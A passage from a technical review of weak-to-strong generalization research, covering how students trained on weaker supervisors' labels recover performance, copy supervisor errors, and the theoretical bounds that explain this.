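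Generative finetuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improved models trained on true preferences, so the team gave the ceiling models the same training and calculated PGR from the higher ceiling. PGR also improved when the supervisors received this training.

When the team combined generative finetuning with stopping at the step where accuracy on true labels was highest, PGR reached roughly 30% to 40%. That is comparable to the results on the other tasks, but choosing that step requires true labels, which would be unavailable when supervising a superhuman model.

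These results support the salience explanation without proving it. People or stronger models wrote some of the responses, so the student may have learned something about good answers from their text. Repeating the experiment with only responses from weaker models would test this, but Burns and colleagues left that to future work. Pythia experiments by Yao, Wang and colleagues offer some independent support, as they linked success on harmlessness preferences to salience.

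### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

A reward model will have to score responses to requests when both are unlike those in its training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well weakly supervised students do this, using three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The researchers trained each supervisor and student on one dataset, then tested them on that dataset and the other two in the same category.

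The datasets differ in more than subject matter. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens, compared with 162 in Anthropic Helpful. People compared the responses in both datasets, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's evaluations. The preferred response is the longer one in 59% of Anthropic Helpful's pairs but only 34% of pairs in RAIL, a harmlessness dataset. A model that learned from Anthropic Helpful to favor long answers would do badly on RAIL.

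The researchers used one supervisor and one student from each of two families. The Llama models had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models had 1.7 billion and 8 billion. Anthropic's chat-preference experiments, by Wen and colleagues, also used a single student size, so neither study shows whether larger students recover more.

The table gives average accuracy over all six datasets, with each model tested on the dataset it was trained on. The anchored students used a new method described below. PGR is calculated from these averages.

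| Family | Supervisor | Naive student | Anchored student | Ceiling | Naive PGR | Anchored PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 77.3% | 79.9% | 80.6% | 80.4% | 0.84 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3 | 78.8% | 78.6% | 80.1% | 80.1% | −0.16 | 0.97 |

Naive recovery was much higher than in the 2023 study for Llama and slightly negative for Qwen3. All six Llama students beat their supervisors, but only three of the six Qwen3 students did. But the gaps between supervisor and ceiling were very small. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, the Qwen3 supervisor scored 87.97% and the ceiling was 88.05%, so the naive student's score of 88.79% gives a PGR of about 1,000% for a gain of less than one percentage point. These figures do not show that reward modeling has become easy, because the gaps were so small and because the models, unlike the base models in the 2023 study, had already been trained as chat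 assistants.

Results on unfamiliar datasets were much further from the ceiling. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that dataset but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing scores 50%. A Llama model of the same size trained on Anthropic Helpful's true preferences scored 72.6%. Across all such tests, naive students were 6.4 points behind a strong model trained on true preferences from the test dataset, compared with 1.0 point on familiar datasets.

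Weak supervision caused little of that shortfall, so most of it would remain even with a perfect supervisor. Strong models trained on true preferences from one dataset were already 5.2 points behind when tested on another, and weak labels widened the gap by 1.15 points.

By the reported accuracies, naive students still did better than their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar data and were level or almost level in the other two. Their average lead was 2.4 points, twice the 1.2 points on familiar data. Both models did worse on unfamiliar preferences, but the supervisor's accuracy usually fell more.

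### Drift and anchoring

Le and colleagues suspect that finetuning on weak labels shifts the student's internal representations toward features specific to its training dataset and away from more general ones. They compared the activations of finetuned Llama models with those of the original model and found the largest changes in the middle and final layers.

Their remedy, called representation anchoring, penalizes such changes. During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same responses as the student, and the loss includes a penalty for the distance between their activations:

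loss = weak-label loss + λ × mean squared difference in final-layer activations

The constant λ sets how strongly the student is anchored to the frozen copy. The researchers tried 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the smallest worked best. It still reduced drift compared with naive finetuning, while the larger values left the student too little freedom to learn the task. The frozen copy is needed only during training and adds about 14% to training time.

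With anchoring, students matched their ceilings on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, anchoring cut the additional loss from weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23 but could not reduce the 5.2-point loss that remained with true preferences. The ceiling models did not use anchoring, so some of this improvement may come from better finetuning in general. Burns and colleagues avoided that problem by giving their ceiling models the same generative finetuning as their students.

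The improvement from anchoring varied considerably. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. In the same test, the Qwen3 student fell from 59.4%, which matched its supervisor, to 56.8%. A Qwen3 model trained on HelpSteer3's true preferences also scored below that supervisor, at 58.4%, which suggests that the preferences in the two datasets reflect different criteria.

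The evidence that drift causes the problem is suggestive at best. The activation comparisons show how far a model moved, but not whether it moved toward features of its training dataset. To find out what information remained, Le and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen activations of the students trained on HelpSteer3, using that dataset's true preferences. The classifier was more accurate with the anchored student than with the naive one on both unfamiliar datasets, by 4.9 points on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback, and it was also 4.1 points more accurate on HelpSteer3. The naive student may have lost information about preferences more generally, because if it had only specialized in HelpSteer3, we would expect its activations to be at least as useful on that dataset as the anchored student's.

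Other ways of limiting finetuning, such as stopping earlier and penalizing changes to the model's parameters, also helped the HelpSteer3-trained Llama student on unfamiliar data. Compared with anchoring, the parameter penalty scored about a point higher on UltraFeedback but 4 points lower on Anthropic Helpful. The gains from these other methods support the broader idea that students benefit from keeping more of what they learned in pretraining, whether or not drift in the final layer is the main problem.

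Le and colleagues also tested the Llama reward models on a more practical task, picking the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Anchoring raised the success rate from 45.2% to 48.9% for the student trained on HelpSteer3, and by one to two percentage points for those trained on the other two helpfulness datasets. They have not yet used anchored reward models to train an assistant.

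## How often students copy supervisor errors, and which ones

Researchers also compare, question by question, the student's answers with the supervisor's, because PGR does not distinguish errors the student copied from errors it made on its own.

### Agreement and accuracy

On a yes-or-no task, three numbers determine the student's accuracy. Call the supervisor's accuracy *w*. Let *a* be the share of the supervisor's right answers that the student also gives, and *e* the share of its wrong answers that the student repeats. With only two possible answers, a student that departs from a wrong one must be right, so:

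student accuracy = w·a + (1 − w)(1 − e)

The first term counts the right answers the student kept, and the second counts the errors it corrected. Student-supervisor agreement, the share of questions on which both give the same answer, has a similar formula:

agreement = w·a + (1 − w)·e

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, the student keeps 95% of those right answers, and the ceiling is 90%. The student's PGR then depends only on how many of the supervisor's errors it repeats.

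| Errors repeated (e) | Student accuracy | Agreement | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.5% | 96.5% | −0.175 |
| 70% | 75.5% | 87.5% | 0.275 |
| 50% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 0.575 |
| 40% | 84.5% | 78.5% | 0.725 |

*Invented scores, calculated from the two formulas.*

When a task has two possible answers, the student's agreement with its supervisor minus its accuracy equals (1 − w)(2e − 1), where *w* is the supervisor's accuracy and *e* is the share of the supervisor's errors that the student copies. The student therefore matches the true answers more often than the labels it trained on exactly when it copies fewer than half of those errors. Burns and colleagues saw this in a handful of settings when they used the auxiliary confidence loss, an added training term that rewards a student for its own confident predictions. The loss lowered agreement mainly by reducing the number of errors the student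 copied.

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor while copying most of the supervisor's errors. In the example, the supervisor gets 30 of every 100 questions wrong, and the student gets 3.5 wrong that the supervisor got right. To beat the supervisor, the student needs to correct more than 3.5 of the 30 errors, which it could do while repeating 88% of them.

Chess puzzles are different because a student can replace its supervisor's wrong move with another wrong move, so lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and its student keeps 90% of those solutions and solves 10% of the remaining puzzles. The student's accuracy is then 26%. If it repeats 50% of the supervisor's wrong moves, the two agree on 58% of the puzzles. If it repeats only 30%, agreement falls to 42%, but accuracy is still 26%.

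### Larger students repeated fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that, with naive finetuning, students' agreement with their supervisors was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, across all three kinds of task and all model sizes. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. When agreement is higher than that, the supervisor errors that the student repeats outnumber the questions that only the student gets wrong.

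Agreement with the supervisor fell as students got larger, again on all three kinds of task. For the language tasks and reward modeling, the researchers looked separately at the questions the supervisor got wrong, and larger students repeated fewer of those errors. On the language tasks, the decline in agreement was especially strong on these questions. The decline also appeared when they measured cross-entropy instead of counting matching answers, so it did not depend on the threshold for counting an answer as yes.

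For chess, they reported only overall agreement, which fell as students got larger. Larger students may have stopped copying some of their supervisors' right moves as well as wrong ones. This would fit the accuracy results, since students with the smallest supervisors agreed with them less as student size increased but improved little in accuracy.

The decline surprised Burns and colleagues because larger models have more capacity to reproduce a supervisor's behavior, and in this comparison they were trained to do so without early stopping to limit how much they learned. They suggested that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with the limited data typical of finetuning. Earlier research on distillation had similarly found that students failed to match their teachers' predictions closely even when they had enough capacity.

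Fewer repeated errors do not guarantee a higher PGR. Suppose a supervisor is right 60% of the time and two students each keep 90% of its right answers. The smaller student repeats 80% of the errors and scores 62%, while the larger repeats 75% and scores 64%. If their ceilings are 70% and 80%, both have a PGR of 0.2. Something similar may have happened in reward modeling, where larger students repeated fewer errors but PGR did not clearly improve.

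### Copied errors and shared difficulty

A student may repeat an error because it learned the error from the labels, or because it would have got the question wrong anyway. Suppose a supervisor gets 30% of yes-or-no questions wrong and the ceiling model gets 10% wrong, all of them questions the supervisor also got wrong. The ceiling model would then repeat a third of the supervisor's errors, even though it never trained on weak labels.

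Larger models make fewer mistakes of their own, so they should repeat fewer of the supervisor's errors even if they are just as prone to copying. This makes the trend with size harder to interpret. A better measure of copying would count only the errors that the student could have avoided.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* trained 180 students, one for each combination of 12 pairs of open models and 15 of the original language tasks. The researchers sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether a copy of the strong model trained on true answers was right. They trained the students with the confidence loss, so students trained without it would probably have copied more of the supervisors' errors.

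| Supervisor | Strong model trained on true answers | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | about 10% |

Students corrected 71.9% of the supervisor errors they could have avoided and repeated the other 28.1% (first row). On questions that both of the other models got wrong, students repeated about 90% of the errors, but most of these questions were probably too hard for them. The researchers think the 10% that students didn't repeat may be due to chance, because about the same share of predictions changed when they changed only which half of the data the models were trained on.

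The study's average accuracies let us estimate how common each case was. The supervisors answered 79.2% of questions correctly, and at least one of the two comparison models was right on 89.2%. The supervisors therefore got 20.8% of questions wrong, including about 10% that the strong model could answer and 10.8% that it could not. Together with the table, these figures imply that the students repeated about 60% of all supervisor errors, but that less than a quarter of the repeated errors were on questions the strong model got right. The estimate is rough because it combines averages across tasks and model pairs, but it suggests that counting repeated errors can greatly exaggerate copying.

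Students copied more supervisor errors on the questions they had trained on. On those questions, they corrected 56% of the errors that the strong model could avoid, compared with 71.9% on new questions. They had evidently memorized some wrong labels without learning a rule that would produce the same kind of error elsewhere.

The second row of the table shows a benefit of imitation. Students were right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the strong model got wrong, far more than the 10% that chance changes might produce. They had learned some things from their supervisors that the strong model had not learned from true answers, and a student that never imitated its supervisor would miss these.

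### Errors learned late in training

If a student learns the supervisor's errors more slowly than it learns the task, its accuracy should rise at first and then fall. Burns and colleagues tracked students' accuracy on true preferences during reward model training. Accuracy typically rose throughout when student and supervisor were close in size, but when the student was much larger, it often rose and then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data.

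These students saw each example at most once, so this overfitting must have come from learning the supervisor's systematic errors rather than from memorizing repeated examples.

To estimate how much this hurt performance, the researchers found the training step where each student did best on true answers. Stopping there would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling. On the language tasks, it would have raised PGR by about 15 points compared with the end of training, and by about 10 compared with stopping at the point chosen using weak labels. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy test scores is partly luck.

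Weak labels are a poor guide to when to stop training. In the first table of this section, when a student goes from repeating 40% of its supervisor's errors to 70%, its accuracy falls from 84.5% to 75.5%. Its agreement with the supervisor rises from 78.5% to 87.5%, so anyone checking it against weak labels would think it was improving.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping among the reasons theorists have given for why a student might not fully absorb its teacher's errors, and the overfitting results fit this explanation.

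Burns and colleagues also tried to limit imitation with standard techniques such as penalizing large parameter values more heavily, switching off random parts of the network during training, and restricting how finetuning could change each layer. None gave a significant improvement, although the team did not tune them thoroughly. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students agree less with their supervisors, especially early in training, but the students were no more accurate, since lower agreement helps only if the student gives up more wrong answers than right ones.

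### Changing the errors but not the error rate

The experiments so far don't show which kinds of error are easiest to copy. To find out, Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors whose errors they could control.

The simplest experiment used SciQ, a dataset of science questions. The team ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, which represent each question as a long list of numbers, or features. They then trained linear classifiers on these features, giving the supervisors only the first part of the list and the students all of it. A student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features.

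The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000. The students improved very little on their supervisors and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

For comparison, the team randomly flipped some of the true answers until the labels were as accurate as each supervisor's. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels.

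A student copies supervisor errors that it can predict from the question. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, nothing in a question indicates whether its label is wrong. With enough data, the student gets the lowest cross-entropy by assigning 70% probability to the true answer every time, so its top answer is always right. If the wrong labels all belong to questions with some recognizable feature, the student gets the lowest cross-entropy by giving the wrong answer whenever that feature appears.

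In a third version, the team combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The students filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so their accuracy came close to the original supervisor's. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes a related principle for linear students, which inherit the supervisor errors they can represent and may filter out the rest.

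#### Errors on long, short and difficult questions

Burns and colleagues then finetuned full models on several of the language datasets. They again started from true answers and flipped as many labels as a real weak supervisor got wrong, but chose them in different ways:

- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident
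- on the questions where the ceiling model was most confidently correct

PGR varied widely between these sets of labels, even though all were equally accurate. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much its student will recover unless one also knows what kinds of mistakes the supervisor makes.

The type of error also affected how training progressed. With a real weak supervisor, students often improved for a while before they began to learn its errors. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster, presumably because length is easy to detect. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. This suggests that a weak model's errors are harder to learn than a simple rule about length but easier to learn than random errors.

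A weak supervisor's correct labels may come mostly from easy questions, so the team repeated their easy-puzzle chess experiment with language questions, training models on correct answers to easy questions only. They defined a question's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that could answer it reliably, and used the same number of training examples at every difficulty level. Accuracy generally rose when they included harder questions, but large models trained only on easy ones still often did well.

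#### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

In the most extreme experiment on imitation, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" A student could then match the supervisor perfectly by copying one word.

Average PGR was 0.002 with naive finetuning, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was 0.046 (±0.108), down from about 0.8. This average is not clearly different from zero, although a few tasks showed a worthwhile gain.

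The students had the same pretraining and the same supervisors as before. Their knowledge of the tasks had not changed, but almost none of it showed in their answers once copying was easy enough. This is strong evidence that recovery in the main experiments depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to predict.

Larger students may copy fewer of a small model's errors because those errors are hard for them to predict. Human errors could be much easier to predict for a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and a larger model might predict them better. The trend with student size may therefore not hold when the supervisors are human. Burns and colleagues considered this difference between human and model errors one of the main ways their experiments might be too optimistic.

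### Supervisors that rely on misleading cues

Real supervisors can also make systematic errors because of their training data. If most pictures of waterbirds show water in the background, a model may learn to recognize the water instead of the bird. Such a link is called a spurious correlation, and it leads to errors on the minority of pictures that break the pattern, such as one of a landbird over a lake.

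Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, tested how these errors affect students on four image datasets. In Waterbirds and ImageNet-9, the misleading cue is the background. BFFHQ contains faces whose age and gender are correlated, and BG-COCO, which they created, mostly shows cats indoors and dogs outdoors. In each dataset's original training data, at most 5% of the pictures break the pattern.

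The researchers made ten pairs from five pretrained vision models. In each pair, the model that was more accurate on the dataset served as the student. They froze the models, trained only a final classification layer, and varied the share of minority pictures in the supervisor's and student's training data. They measured how far the student's accuracy exceeded the supervisor's on a test set in which half the pictures broke the pattern.

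In 36 of the 40 combinations of dataset and model pair, students gained more when their own data contained more minority pictures, provided the supervisor had trained on balanced data. When the supervisor had trained on the original, imbalanced data, giving the student balanced data reduced its gain in 32 of the 40 combinations.

In this experiment, the biased supervisor also labels the student's data, so balancing that data, the usual remedy for spurious correlations, can reinforce the bias. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 40% of minority pictures and 5% of the others. In a set of 1,000 pictures, about 20 minority pictures will have wrong labels if the minority makes up 5% of the set, and 200 will if it makes up half. The student then has ten times as many examples from which to learn to call a landbird over water a waterbird.

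Liu and colleagues also derived a theory for a simplified regression problem, in which the student's advantage tends to shrink as the difference between the two minority shares grows. The experiments broadly agree, although some model pairs showed the opposite trend.

#### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues proposed a remedy that does not require anyone to identify the minority pictures. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they select the pictures on which the student is most confident and retrain it on those, still using the supervisor's labels. They also replace cross-entropy with a loss that gives less weight to labels the student finds implausible:

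loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the weak label, and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with cross-entropy, this loss multiplies each label's influence on training by p^q. If the student gives a label a 5% probability and *q* is 0.7, the label has about 12% of the influence it would have under cross-entropy. As *q* approaches 0, the loss becomes cross-entropy.

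The table shows the average relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training, so an 8% improvement would take a student from 75% accuracy to 81%. "Worst group" means accuracy on the group of pictures the model handles worst. ImageNet-9 does not define such groups.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor data, imbalanced student data: overall | Worst group | Imbalanced supervisor data, balanced student data: overall | Worst group |
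|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3% | 10.1% | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5% | 11.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% | – | 11.2% | – |

Retraining improved overall accuracy in 67 of the 70 cases tested. On Waterbirds, it also helped more than the confidence loss did.

With a biased supervisor and balanced student data, most of the benefit came from selecting confident examples. On Waterbirds, using all the pictures instead lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, while going back to cross-entropy lowered it by 1 point. The confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct labels, so retraining worked largely by removing pictures the supervisor was likely to mislabel. Accuracy on the worst group rose even though the student saw fewer minority pictures, which suggests that the wrong labels on those pictures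 had hurt more than the pictures had helped.

The researchers chose the share of examples to keep and the value of *q* by trying several combinations. This would be harder in practice without a balanced set of correctly labeled pictures to compare them on. The study also does not directly measure the effect of student size, since its models differ in design and training method. It is unclear how well results from frozen vision models apply to finetuned language models.

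### Whether similarity predicts the gain

If recovery depends on which errors the supervisor makes, it might be possible to predict it by comparing the two models before weak-to-strong training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tests this with a measure of similarity that allows for chance agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

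Suppose one model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and another on 70%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 62% of questions, because both would be right on 56% and both wrong on 6%. If they actually agree on 81%, their similarity is 0.5, which is the 19 points above 62% divided by the 38 points between 62% and 100%. The researchers used a version based on the models' probabilities, so two models that narrowly disagree count as more similar than two that confidently disagree.

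They measured how similar each supervisor was to its untrained student, then how much training on weak labels improved the student's accuracy. Like Uzunoğlu and colleagues, they measured the improvement from the student's own initial accuracy, not the supervisor's.

Students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflected differences in accuracy. Controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student weakened it to −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation.

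Even the smaller figure may partly reflect how the researchers measured the gain. A student that starts with little knowledge of a task will give probabilities close to 50%, so the formula gives it a similarity near zero with any supervisor. Such a student also has the most room to improve. Controlling for accuracy should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. The researchers also left out some weak supervisors after finding that their labels made students worse on certain tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about very poor supervisors.

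Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between model pairs on the same task. The correlation therefore helps explain why students improve more on some tasks than on others. It is much weaker evidence that choosing a less similar supervisor for a particular task would help. Testing that would require making a supervisor less similar without making it less capable, which the researchers describe as an open problem.

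A comparison of 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Each model was compared with others of roughly the same ability, so this result is consistent with the finding that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisors' errors. But if the trend also holds between weaker and stronger models, future students may have less to gain from their supervisors' labels.

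## Mathematical accounts of why a student can beat its labels

In the 2023 study, larger students copied their supervisors less, even though they had more capacity to reproduce them exactly, errors included.

Theorists have mainly studied why a student can beat its labels using much simpler models, such as linear regression, because they can calculate the student's error exactly. They have found several ways training can keep a student from copying its supervisor's errors. Few of these depend directly on student size, and some suggest a larger student should do worse.

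### A bound based on disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks in which a model predicts a number, and measured error as the average squared difference from the true answer. Their student already has a fixed internal representation of each input from pretraining. Finetuning only chooses how to turn that representation into an answer. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

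- The functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set.
- The true function is in the set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's.

Under these assumptions:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the average squared difference between their answers.

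For example, suppose two equally common essays are paraphrases of each other and both deserve a score of 3. The supervisor gives one a 5 and the other a 3, so its average squared error is 2. The student represents the two essays identically, so it has to give them the same score. A score of 4 for both fits the labels best and gives the student an error of 1. Its misfit is also 1, so the bound holds with equality.

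A student that could tell the essays apart would score them 5 and 3, as the supervisor did, so misfit and gain would both be zero. The same happens whenever the student's set of functions contains the supervisor's function, because that function is then the closest match to the supervisor.

The proof is short. Write *f* for the true function, *w* for the supervisor, *s* for the student and E for the average over inputs. The set contains *s* and *f*, so by convexity it also contains every function s + t(f − s) with *t* between 0 and 1. None of these can be closer to *w* than *s* is:

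E[(s + t(f − s) − w)²] ≥ E[(s − w)²]

Expanding the left side and canceling gives:

2t·E[(f − s)(s − w)] + t²·E[(f − s)²] ≥ 0

Dividing by *t* and letting it shrink to zero leaves E[(f − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0. The supervisor's error expands in a similar way:

E[(f − w)²] = E[(f − s)²] + E[(s − w)²] + 2·E[(f − s)(s − w)]

The last term cannot be negative, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

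A larger student affects the theorem in two opposing ways. Its set of functions is more likely to contain the true function, but also more likely to contain the supervisor's. For this reason, Charikar and colleagues define a strong model by the quality of its representation instead of its size. In one simulation, an eight-layer network outperformed its two-layer supervisor. When they cut pretraining from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, the two-layer network learned the better representation and the models' roles reversed.

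#### How well the bound fits real data

A more realistic version of the theorem allows for a limited number of weak labels and a student that can only approximate the truth. Both add error terms to the bound. In simulations the gain was very close to the misfit, but the two matched less closely on real data.

One test used a pretrained model of molecules as the student and eight much smaller supervisors. Subtracting the misfit from a supervisor's error should give an upper limit on the student's error. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fats, this limit ranged from 0.90 to 1.20, but the student's error ranged from 1.07 to 1.24 and exceeded the limit in all eight cases. On a dataset about solubility in water, the limit was negative for four supervisors, which is impossible for a squared error. The extra error terms must therefore have been substantial. Even so, the supervisor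 with the lowest limit produced the best student on both datasets, though not on a third.

Unlike this setting, the language tasks in the 2023 study involve classification, cross-entropy loss and finetuning of the whole model. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the bound to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends it to KL divergence, a related measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

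Convexity is harder to justify. It holds when finetuning adjusts only a final linear layer that outputs a number. It generally fails when finetuning changes the whole network, because a single network of the same size usually cannot compute the average of two networks' outputs exactly. Mulgund and Pabbaraju partly get around this by letting the student be a weighted average of *k* models, which adds an error term that vanishes as *k* grows. When Charikar and colleagues broke convexity in a simulation by adding a nonlinear step to the output, the gain still tracked the misfit.

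The bound implies that a student's disagreement with its supervisor is an improvement if the assumptions are met, but it does not explain why larger students disagree more. The assumptions are not always met in practice, since adding random noise to the weak labels in the 2023 study increased disagreement without making students more accurate.

### Which errors the student inherits

When the true function is partly beyond the student's reach, disagreement is a less reliable guide. Li and Cai give an exact formula for a linear student that finds the closest available function to its supervisor's:

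student's error = the part of the truth it cannot represent + the part of the supervisor's error it can represent

Both parts are average squared sizes. Giving the student more features shrinks the first part and enlarges the second, so adding an independent feature helps only if it captures more of the truth than of the supervisor's error.

Equally accurate supervisors can differ greatly in how useful they are to a student. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would result if the student misses a part of the truth of size 2 and the supervisor's error has two components, of size 4 and 1. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the smaller component, and 2 + 4 = 6, worse than its supervisor's, if it can represent only the larger one.

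Unlabeled data cannot always show which situation applies. In another of their examples, the supervisor, the student and the misfit between them are the same under two possible truths, but the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's under one and 3 lower under the other. The misfit bound does not apply here because both truths lie partly outside the student's set.

The formula explains the artificial SciQ experiment, in which students could represent nearly all of their supervisors' errors and barely improved on them. A larger language model pretrained separately from its supervisor may lack features that easily represent some of the supervisor's mistakes, and the formula would then predict less copying. But the formula is exact only when the student's answers depend linearly on its labels, as when training adjusts a final layer on frozen features, and this condition does not hold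 under full finetuning.

### Errors with correctly labeled neighbors

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) presents an argument for classification that does not need convexity. It separates two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than its labels on the kind of examples the supervisor labeled. In coverage expansion, the student also does well on examples the supervisor did not label.

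The argument depends on similar examples, called neighbors. Suppose a supervisor mislabels an enthusiastic film review but correctly labels several paraphrases of it. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can repeat the mistake only by getting the paraphrases wrong too. It would then match one of the supervisor's labels and miss several, so ordinary training favors correcting the mistake.

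For this to work, the student has to be robust, meaning it usually gives neighbors the same answer. The supervisor must also be wrong on fewer than half of the examples in each true class. Finally, the data must satisfy expansion, which ensures that correct and incorrect labels are well mixed among neighbors. If the expansion constant *c* is 0.8, any sufficiently large group containing half of the correctly labeled examples must have neighbors among at least 40% of the incorrectly labeled ones. The expansion condition applies only to groups that correspond to answers the student could learn to give.

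For a fully robust student and a supervisor with error rate α, the bound is:

student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, *c* is 0.8 and the student disagrees with 16% of the labels. Its error is then at most 16% − 4% = 12%. Without expansion, the only guarantee would be an error of at most 36%.

Coverage expansion needs a similar condition on the unlabeled examples, which must have enough neighbors among both correctly and incorrectly labeled ones.

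Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if the reverse was true. Otherwise it gave no label. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly and learn nothing else. They instead trained a linear classifier on representations from SentenceBERT, a model pretrained to represent the meaning of sentences.

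| True sentiment | Measured *c* | Wrong labels | Student's errors on labeled reviews | Student's errors on unlabeled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

*Student errors are the worst of five training runs.*

The student corrected many of the wrong labels on negative reviews, where expansion was strong, but made no net corrections on positive ones. On unlabeled reviews, it did much better than guessing in both classes. Finding *c* exactly would require checking every pattern of answers the student could learn. The researchers checked only a sample, so the true values may be lower than the measured ones.

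The theorem does not include student size, but size could matter in two ways. A more flexible student can learn more patterns of answers, which makes the expansion condition harder to satisfy. But better pretraining may make a student more consistent across paraphrases. This second effect seems plausible for language models and would help explain why larger students copied fewer errors.

Pseudolabel correction is the relevant effect for the 2023 language tasks, because the supervisors labeled every example. The theory does not cover the later chess experiment with open models, where supervisors got well over half the puzzles wrong.

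### Noise and regularization

Some of a supervisor's errors arise because it has too little training data and picks up accidental patterns in its examples. Statisticians call this kind of error variance. Regularization reduces variance by penalizing large coefficients, which shrinks them toward zero. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) showed that a student can add regularization its supervisor lacked.

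Suppose the true rule gives one feature a weight of 1 and another a weight of 0, but the supervisor has learned weights of 1 and 0.4. The squared error in its weights is 0.16. Shrinking both weights by 10% gives 0.9 and 0.36 and lowers the error to about 0.14. Halving only the second weight would lower it to 0.04.

Uniform shrinkage lets a student beat its supervisor only under certain conditions. In Moniri and Hassani's model, where both use ordinary ridge regression (linear regression with a uniform penalty), the supervisor's penalty must have been below the optimum. If the student has more labels than features, any sufficiently small penalty on the student will then work. If it has more features than labels, its penalty must fall within a certain range, and for some supervisors no penalty works. Having more features per label therefore makes it harder for the student to beat its supervisor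 in this model.

Selective shrinkage is more powerful, and a student that uses it can beat even an optimally regularized supervisor. Moniri and Hassani suggest that better pretraining could have this effect by making some features easier to use than others, which is close to the idea of salience. This gives a larger student an advantage if its pretraining favors features that matter for the task, but the model doesn't guarantee that it will.

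These results assume fixed features, but Moniri and Hassani point out that students in the 2023 study gained substantially more when finetuning could change their features. They therefore also analyzed two-layer networks that learn features. In their analysis, the task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part shared with many other tasks. The supervisor can learn only the easy part. A pretrained student learns the easy part from the supervisor's labels and keeps what it learned about the hard part during pretraining.

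*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a similar case where a larger two-layer network starts with relevant knowledge and trains on a smaller one's outputs. It analyzes many training steps, whereas the earlier analysis covered one step on the first layer. These models resemble language model finetuning more closely than ridge regression does. They support the view that labels can bring out existing knowledge, but they assume the student has that knowledge.

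### Learning some patterns before others

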